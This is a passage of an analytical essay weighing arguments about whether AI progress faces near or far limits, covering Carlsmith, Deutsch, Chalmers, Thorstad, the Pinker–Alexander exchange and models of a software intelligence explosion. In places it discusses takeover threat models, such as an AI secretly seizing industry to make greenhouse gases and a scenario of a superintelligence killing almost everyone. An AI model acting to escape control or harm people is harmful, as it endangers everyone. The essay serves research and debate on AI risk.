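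Yudkowsky also thinks that people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so they rate each likely step too low, and a motivated sceptic can make the answer as low as they like by listing more steps. He cited the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, agreeing that people can misuse the method but defending careful use of it. Carlsmith defends the method more strongly by pointing out that an argument with few premises can hide the conditions it needs, and that some outcomes do need many. As a check, he restated his own argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent. But he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, and doubted that the check removed much bias.

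A detailed forecast tends to seem too probable when told as a story, and too improbable when broken into a list of steps with a probability for each. The list is still the better starting point, because other people can see which probability they disagree with.

### Several routes to one outcome

A list of steps describes one route to an outcome, and there may be others. An argument is conjunctive if everything in it must hold, and disjunctive if any one of several things would be enough. Suppose there are three separate routes to transformative AI and each has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49 percent. A critic could therefore correctly judge each route unlikely and still be wrong to conclude that the outcome is unlikely.

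The figure of 49 percent assumes that the three routes are independent. If they all need the same scientific advance, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls towards 20 percent. Connections of this kind make a long chain of required steps more likely to be completed, but they make a long list of alternative routes less likely to yield a success. Forecasters who complain that critics ignore such connections between steps should also look for them between routes.

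*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argues that AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans. The argument is disjunctive because it lists many possible advantages of such AI, including speed and mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher, and Nate Soares of MIRI have both argued that AI catastrophe is disjunctive too. Soares, who puts the chance of ruin above 90 percent, has complained that people think he is predicting a narrow path to disaster, when he thinks the path to survival is the narrow one.

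Carlsmith accepts that the product of his premises' probabilities is a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. People might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, though, because he would worry much less if one of his premises were false. Whether the missing routes matter depends on how probable they are, so a forecaster who calls an outcome disjunctive still has to estimate their probability.

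### Turning the count round

A safe or uneventful future also needs many things to hold. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans into five types. Four involve an intent to kill, by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself, and the fifth is unintended. Critch and Tsimerman point out that survival requires preventing all five, so survival is the conjunctive outcome.

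They also call this a tautology, and it doesn't establish how probable survival is. If each kind of disaster has a 90 percent chance of being avoided, the chance of avoiding all five is 59 percent. That rises to 95 percent if each has a 99 percent chance of being avoided. On an ordinary day, almost everyone avoids traffic accidents, fires, falls and electrocution.

Sceptics can make a similar mistake by treating a long list of steps as a refutation, but some examine the steps themselves. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal (2026), who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of doom, want people to examine the pathways to catastrophe and the mathematics behind the estimates. They discuss a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads but found it plausible that AI could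 cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The two writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not make more warheads. This is a good objection, and it does not depend on the number of steps.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), describes four ways humanity could survive AI. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, people might stop developing it, its goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, and if that chance is 80 percent, it is about 41 percent.

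In a reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that this method errs in the opposite direction from Carlsmith's. Any list of routes will miss some, so listing routes to catastrophe underestimates the risk and listing routes to survival overestimates it. Dung's example of a missed route to survival is a world with many powerful AI systems, none aligned with human goals, which prevent one another from taking over. He recommends using the first kind of list for a lower bound on the risk and the second for an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong.

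Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend is unlikely to stay away for any other reason. But the analogy makes Dung's worry look less serious than it is, because hosts have seen many guests cancel and know the usual reasons, while nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superintelligence.

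### When counting steps is informative

Counting steps is informative when the forecaster breaks both outcomes into equally detailed steps and estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened. The simplest way to do this is to ask the same questions about both outcomes and follow each possible answer through to an outcome.

Suppose the dispute is about whether AI will transform society by 2050. A forecaster gives present methods a 40 percent chance of being good enough. If they fall short, there is a 30 percent chance that researchers find a replacement in time. If either approach works, there is a 70 percent chance that people keep developing it rather than ban it or stop funding it.

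| What happens | Calculation | Probability | Transformation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods work and people carry on | 0.4 × 0.7 | 28% | Yes |
| Present methods work but people stop | 0.4 × 0.3 | 12% | No |
| A replacement works and people carry on | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 12.6% | Yes |
| A replacement works but people stop | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 5.4% | No |
| Present methods stall and nobody finds a replacement | 0.6 × 0.7 | 42% | No |

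A sceptic could say that transformation requires present methods to work and people to carry on, which has a 28 percent chance, and conclude that there is a 72 percent chance it won't happen. An enthusiast could say that an uneventful future requires present methods to stall and every replacement to fail, which has a 42 percent chance, and conclude that transformation has a 58 percent chance. Both use correct numbers from the same table, but the sceptic leaves out replacement methods and the enthusiast leaves out the possibility that people stop. When both are included, the chance of transformation is about 41 percent.

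*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses this kind of division. It adds the probability of permanent disaster through a specified AI catastrophe to the probability of permanent disaster without one, for example because people gradually lose control of their institutions. The two terms cover every case by definition. However, Dung warns that a category for everything else is hard to estimate when nobody has thought of what might be in it, so one of the two terms can still be a guess.

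If the forecaster raised the table's estimate of the chance of finding a replacement method from 30 to 60 percent, and changed nothing else, the probability of transformation would rise from 41 to 53 percent. The two sides would do better to discuss the evidence for that estimate than to compare how many steps their forecasts need.

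## The argument that no nearby limit should be assumed

Defenders of the far-limit hypothesis appeal to the simplicity of a continuing trend, but they also cite facts about physics and biology. They think these facts make it unlikely that technology has a ceiling near its present level, or that intelligence has one near the human level.

### Deutsch's dichotomy

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the most general of these arguments in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His central claim is that, with the right knowledge, people could achieve any physical transformation in a given time and with given resources, unless the laws of nature forbid it. Eliason's notes, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, quote the claim in full.

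Deutsch argues that no transformation could be both allowed by the laws of nature and impossible to achieve with any amount of knowledge. If no technology could ever bring about some transformation, whatever people knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, so this one would follow from some law, and that law would forbid the transformation. Anyone who asserts a permanent barrier is therefore asserting a law of nature or a consequence of one, and should be able to identify the law.

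Scientists can sometimes show by calculation that a limit exists. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. According to *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a sceptical talk about AI by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, they were confident in the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has produced a comparable calculation showing that AI must stop near the human level, or that human life cannot extend beyond 120 years.

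The dichotomy is less useful for forecasting than it looks, because it depends so heavily on the condition "given the right knowledge". In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from the book, Deutsch applies the dichotomy to disease and death, and says it holds "trivially" for both. Another of his examples, which Sivers copied into his reading notes, *The Beginning of Infinity*, is a nuclear fusion reactor. Physicists are confident that no law forbids one, so building it can only be a matter of knowing how. But when Deutsch wrote this, physicists had worked on fusion power for about sixty years without building a reactor that produced more energy than it consumed.

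A limit can also exist long before anyone discovers it. In 1928 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. Eight years later Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. A sceptic who doubted in 1930 that the procedure was possible would have been right, even without being able to name the theorem that rules it out.

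People may also never do something that no law of nature forbids. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the example of nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which enthusiasts promised in the 1960s, in a 2022 exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker thinks they will almost certainly never arrive, because they would be very hard to make and hardly worth having. Deutsch's dichotomy correctly classes them as achievable, but that doesn't help anyone predict whether they will be made and sold.

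Deutsch does not use the dichotomy to make forecasts. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims knowledge that nobody can have yet. Forecasts of future discoveries are prophecy, since anyone who could state a discovery in advance would already have made it. He takes this from Karl Popper, and Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* describes him as a follower of Popper.

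He has also long doubted that current methods lead to general intelligence. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he compared building such an AI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we make them tall enough. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether he would change his mind if a future model worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) recounts how, a year later, OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That meets part of the condition, though mathematicians had chosen the problem and stated it precisely.

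Deutsch offers believers in superintelligence only limited support for another reason. He rejects the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's suggestion that the universe may be stranger than we can suppose, and holds that people can in principle understand anything that is understandable. An AI could think faster and remember more than we do, but on his view there is no higher kind of understanding for it to reach. So he believes in unlimited progress while treating the human mind as a special threshold. The far-limit hypothesis is compatible with this view, because a great many human-level minds working at high speed might be enough to transform society.

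### Why the human level should not be a ceiling

Most other defenders of the far-limit hypothesis deny that the human level of intelligence is special. Natural selection shaped the brain under constraints that engineers do not share. Aaronson argued to Pinker in 2022 that the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy budget all limited the brain's size, and that our ancestors gained nothing from being good at algebraic number theory. It would be odd if such a process had produced intelligence near the limit of what physics allows.

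The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence* (2014) and suggests that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. Biological evolution is slow, and civilisation developed quickly once our ancestors were capable of it. The first species intelligent enough to start one would therefore still be close to that minimum when it began to build computers.

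David Chalmers, another philosopher, set out the most careful version of the case in *The Singularity* (2010). It has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI of at least human-level intelligence, absent defeaters.
2. If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters.
3. If there is, there will soon afterwards be AI far more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters.

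Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence before too long. His timescales are generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon afterwards" meaning within decades. By "far more intelligent" he means at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse.

In support of the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should manage it too. The second premise requires what he calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, and copying a brain neuron by neuron might not be either. For the third premise, he supposes that a more intelligent designer can design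 a system that is more intelligent again, and that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design. (The philosopher David Thorstad has replied to both Chalmers and Bostrom that improvements may become harder to find.)

Chalmers's conclusion is weaker than it first appears because it holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, and deliberate prevention. His argument could still be sound even if governments permanently banned advanced AI. He treats limits on intelligence as a separate obstacle, so he still has to address them. He accepts that physics and the theory of computation may impose such a limit, but argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it.

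The argument from coincidence is a good one against a ceiling exactly at the human level, but a weaker one against the near-limit hypothesis, which allows a somewhat higher ceiling. On a hypothetical scale, the best humans score 100 and an AI must score 150 to transform society. If AI has reached 100 and a forecaster thinks the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from there to 2,000, the chance that it lies below 150 is 50 in 1,900, or about 3 percent. If the highest conceivable ceiling were 250, the chance would be 33 percent. The choice of scale also matters. If the range still ran to 2,000 but the forecaster spread the probability evenly over doublings instead of points, the chance would be about 14 percent. Nobody has such a scale, so calling a nearby ceiling a coincidence does not establish how unlikely it is.

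A limit near the human level would not be a coincidence if it came from imitation. Language models learn first from human writing, and a program that imitates people might level off at about their ability. In some fields this has not been a barrier. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go without studying any human games, and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. No human text contained a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem either. In both cases there was a reliable way to tell success from failure without copying a person. Where there is no such test, imitation could still hold a system near the human level.

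### What brains and cells prove

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to an example. Cegłowski's talk gives the existence of thinking minds as the first premise of Bostrom's argument. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so no law of nature forbids human-level intelligence in an object of that weight and power.

The human brain does not prove that intelligence above the human level is possible. A defender of the far-limit hypothesis has to add that people could copy such a mind or run it faster. If engineers could make a thousand minds with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann and run them at ten times his speed, the group would far outperform any individual, even though no member could understand anything that he could not have understood. This extension is plausible, but it depends on engineers finding a way to make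 the first such mind.

Throughout history, people could see from birds that objects heavier than air can fly, but they could not tell from this when or how they would build an aeroplane. In 1903 the better-funded attempt, by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, failed, and the Wright brothers succeeded. Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs, as The Korea Times notes. The Wrights' aeroplane did not flap its wings, so birds were a poor guide to the method as well as the date.

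The engineer Eric Drexler based his case for molecular manufacturing on living cells. Cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read instructions from a strand of RNA and link amino acids together in the specified order. Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can follow a program and build complex objects, including parts for other molecular machines. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed that chemists learn to design new proteins as components for such machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described using these first machines to build a second generation, made of tougher materials, that could work outside water.

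The proof is strongest for the first step. In 2003 the biochemist David Baker's laboratory made a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and protein design has since become an established field. But ribosomes make chains of amino acids in water, and the chains then fold by themselves, so ribosomes are not an example of a machine that builds a diamond gear by placing atoms one after another. The chemist Richard Smalley could therefore dispute that Drexler's machines were possible without denying that ribosomes exist.

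Ageing research also has an existence proof in the bowhead whale, which can live for more than 200 years. Being a mammal therefore does not rule out such a lifespan. But a bowhead's genes shape its body from conception, so its long life does not show that any treatment could give a similar lifespan to a person who is already 60.

### The distance to physical ceilings

Physics does limit computation, and defenders of the far-limit hypothesis can estimate how far away those limits are. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with computer chips that run at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second.

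These ratios exaggerate the computer's advantage, because the brain has about a hundred trillion connections working at once. Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report that about 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, though the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about that many.

The best-known ceiling concerns energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat:

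minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules for each bit erased. The H100 draws 700 watts, or 7 × 10^(−13) joules per operation. If an operation erases about 1,000 bits, its Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^(−18) joules, so the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain uses about 2 × 10^(−14) joules per operation. That is 35 times less than the chip uses but still nearly 7,000 times the minimum, so evolution does not seem to have reached this limit either. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle go below it.

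But chips may reach a lower limit first. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that the ordinary kind of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than it was then. Going further would require engineers to invent a different kind of hardware and learn to manufacture it.

More computation also need not bring proportionately more intelligence. Altman has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, a remark that Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes and criticises. If he is right, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. A 200-fold gain in efficiency would then equal only 2.3 tenfold increases, and closing the whole gap to the Landauer limit would equal 5.4. Larger budgets and better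 algorithms would add more. Whether the total is enough to transform society depends on how much each tenfold increase adds to what models can do, which cannot be derived from physics.

### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence is one quantity

All these arguments assume that "more intelligent than a human" describes a direction in which machines can keep moving. Pinker denies this, and he and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued about it in public in the autumn of 2026. Alexander had challenged him to a debate, but Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth, and gave his arguments in writing instead. Alexander replied with his own open letter.

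Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that can be extrapolated from animals to dull humans, clever humans, and superintelligence. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. It is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can acquire only by observation and experiment. In a 2022 essay, *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets".

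Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise in a single number, g. But in the exchange that Aaronson published, he compares g to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines tend to have good sound systems too, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work or show whether anyone could build a "supervehicle". He adds that if a superhuman score on parts of an IQ test were enough for superintelligence, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

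Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument doesn't need a more philosophical one. He cites a 2017 spoof by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions and a snake is both longer and thinner than a person, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. He also cites research finding something like g in rats, primates and birds, and a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores across very different tests.

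That last finding is weaker evidence than Alexander suggests. Developers train each generation of models with more computing power and more data of almost every kind, so most scores would rise together even if the abilities had little else in common. But Alexander's forecast doesn't require a single quantity underlying these abilities, only a process that keeps improving all of them. He grants that AI is better than humans at some things and worse at others, but replies that if everything keeps improving, even the weakest abilities will eventually pass the human level.

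Pinker's best reply is his remark about observation and experiment, because it gives a reason some abilities might stop rising. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes, but a trial of a cancer drug takes years, however clever its designer is. The Korea Times makes a related point about the Manhattan Project, which employed many of the best physicists. Their laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for 4 percent of the cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Such bottlenecks are real, but they more clearly limit how fast change happens than how far it eventually goes. A more capable AI might also design quicker trials or cheaper plants.

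Alexander has the better record on the narrower question of whether larger models would keep improving. In 2022 he predicted that larger models would solve simple word problems that had defeated GPT-3, while Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 solved them. Pinker concedes in his letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He returned to the argument in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with a scenario co-written by Alexander in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Much of the quarrel is about that danger, and someone could reject the scenario without believing that a limit to AI progress is near.

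Alexander says that AI progress will flatten out eventually, but that nobody has a compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular point, such as today's level or just below human level. He therefore treats continued improvement as the default, and calls his account of it, in which intelligence depends on model size and the amount of training data, the most parsimonious. This default is reasonable for the next model or two. Over a longer period, however, he cannot assume that the ceiling lies beyond superintelligence, because there is no compelling argument for placing it there either.

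## The argument that limits should be assumed

A sceptic can expect growth to reach a limit without knowing where that limit is. Most things that grow fast level off eventually, and progress in AI depends on new ideas, chips, electricity, data and time for experiments, any of which could run short. A forecaster who expects fast growth to last therefore has to explain why none of these will run short. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives the most detailed argument of this kind in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

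Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that AI systems will learn to improve themselves, that their general intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and that humanity's fate will come to depend on them. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts the sustained, accelerating growth. He thinks his reasons for doubt place a burden on the hypothesis's defenders to produce strong arguments, and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not met it. He does not claim that these reasons make an intelligence explosion physically impossible.

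The far-limit hypothesis needs much less growth than this. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is slower than most authors who predict an explosion have in mind. In the model of Bostrom's that he criticises, thousandfold growth takes less than eighteen months. Yet a technology that improved a thousandfold in twenty years could easily transform society. Someone could accept that there will be no explosion and still expect slower growth to transform society, so it matters whether Thorstad's reasons also count against steady growth.

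### Thorstad's reasons

Thorstad begins with the rule that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. He uses world population as a warning against extending fast growth into the future. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. But the United Nations projections he cites show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

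A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, responds with a different precedent. Some studies find that the world economy's percentage growth rate has risen over the very long run, so a further increase would continue an old pattern. Because there is a real precedent on each side, calling the claim extraordinary does little to settle the dispute, and the case for a low prior has to rest on Thorstad's other four reasons.

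Bottlenecks are one of them. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, gives recent figures from Anthropic. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. If that meant 26 percent of the working hours, and AI did the work instantly, the remaining 74 percent would still limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. The limit rises to 10 times when AI does 90 percent of the work and to 100 times at 99 percent. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong reason to doubt an explosion while people still do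 much of the research, but a weaker one as the human share approaches zero.

Physical constraints are another reason to assume limits. Thorstad points to the chip industry, where a new factory costs billions of dollars, heat limits how much power engineers can put through a circuit, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Mines, factories and power stations also take time to build. These constraints are good evidence that hardware will not improve a thousandfold overnight, but weaker evidence for a ceiling near the present level. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that ordinary chips had room for a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency, and software can improve without new factories.

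Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

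This argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that rises exponentially. One candidate is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to Chan and colleagues, this length rose from seconds in 2023 to hours or days in 2026 for AI research tasks. Going from ten seconds to ten hours is a 3,600-fold increase. But developers used far more computing power to achieve it, and Thorstad is right that progress would probably slow if computing power stopped growing.

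### Falling research productivity

The remaining reason, that good ideas become harder to find, has the most data behind it. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and those left are warier and live deeper. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from who is working on it.

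The standard measurements come from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that research effort across the US economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. The two figures differ because growth itself slowed. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Productivity also fell for crop yields, for most measures of medical progress and in more than 85 percent of the companies sampled.

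The definition affects what these figures mean. Suppose a team adds ten units a year to a technology's performance. That is 10 percent growth when performance is at 100, but 1 percent when it is at 1,000. By this measure the team's productivity has fallen tenfold, although the team still adds ten units a year. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

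Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), however, quotes a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 that found sharply rising returns to research. The study's explanation is that innovations now become obsolete sooner because companies compete harder to replace one another's technology. If so, part of the apparent decline comes from rivalry between companies rather than a shortage of ideas. But the study covers only manufacturing and does not explain why improving crops and chips required so many more researchers.

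### When AI does the research

Economists often describe research with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = k × A^φ × R^λ

A is the level of the technology, for example how much useful work AI software gets out of a given computer. dA/dt is how fast that level rises, R is the amount of research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress, which gets easier if φ is positive and harder if φ is negative.

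Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k × A^(φ−1) × R^λ

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises whenever φ is below 1. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in nearly every field they examined.

The result can change if AI does all the research. Suppose a fixed stock of computers runs the AI researchers, and doubling A doubles the amount of research they do. R is then c × A, where c is another constant, and the equation becomes:

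growth rate = k × c^λ × A^(φ+λ−1)

As the technology improves, its percentage growth rate rises if φ + λ is greater than 1, falls if the sum is less than 1, and stays constant if it is exactly 1.

Bloom and colleagues provide a case on each side. They assume that λ is 1 and estimate 1 − φ at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the US economy. The table is based on the assumptions that research effort rises in proportion to the technology, which did not happen in either case, and that the first doubling takes two years. Each further doubling takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the one before.

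| | Computer chips | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in research productivity | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| φ | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| φ + λ | 1.8 | −1.4 |
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second doubling | 14 months | 10.6 years |
| Third doubling | 8 months | 56 years |

Research productivity fell in both cases. Growth would accelerate for chips, but their research productivity fell faster because chip companies expanded their research so quickly that they used up the easier ideas sooner. If chip density kept doubling in less and less time in this way, it would become infinite in less than five years. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding at some point, presumably because φ falls as engineers approach physical limits.

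"Ideas get harder to find" establishes that a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth, but not that progress will slow when the number of researchers grows with the technology. *Draft for comment*, an essay for people who study progress, makes a related complaint about readers outside economics who take the work of Bloom and colleagues as proof of coming stagnation.

Bostrom supposed that computing capacity had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which amounts to setting φ at 1 in the equation. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort had risen eighteenfold. But this only lowers φ to about 0.8 for chips, and growth still accelerates if λ is 1. To argue that R doesn't rise in proportion to A, Thorstad has to rely on his other objection, that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. Even if he is right, a company with more efficient software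 could double R by running twice as many copies of the same AI researcher.

Thorstad's objection to Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers argued that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. He answers that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It cannot show that growth will continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

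### Estimates for AI software

Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration using r, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation's terms, r is λ ÷ (1 − φ), so when φ is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, report an estimate of r of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. After adding improvements that these figures leave out, they think r is probably between 1 and 4. They then lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' computing power was also growing while they made this progress. Some of the gains may have come from running more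 and larger experiments, which AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers could not do.

Another 2025 essay, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reaches a similar conclusion for image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Its estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and it describes the data on both research effort and results as poor. In 2026 Chan and colleagues cited central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

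Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from limited data that software alone could not produce one if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones.

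These estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much improvements in AI currently speed up the next round of research. It measures AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. The paper's rough estimate is 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, though it has been rising. Companies are still adding computing power and staff, so AI progress does not have to slow down now even though the estimate is below 15 percent.

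*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the growth equation for treating all research effort as one quantity. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. A million cheap AI researchers who can do nine-tenths of the work cannot replace people in the remaining tenth. An estimate of r from past software progress does not show how hard that tenth will be to automate.

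The estimates are too uncertain to support a confident forecast of an explosion. But most of the central estimates lie above 1, which undermines the claim that diminishing returns make an explosion very unlikely.

### AI as a normal technology

Some sceptics look for limits outside the technology. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI, however important, will spread as electricity and the internet did, at a pace that depends on people and institutions. A better model changes little until companies build products with it, customers adopt the products and organisations rearrange their work. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

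The argument has since moved further from the near-limit hypothesis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In their view, the speed of human and organisational change will limit the speed of transformation more than progress in AI will.

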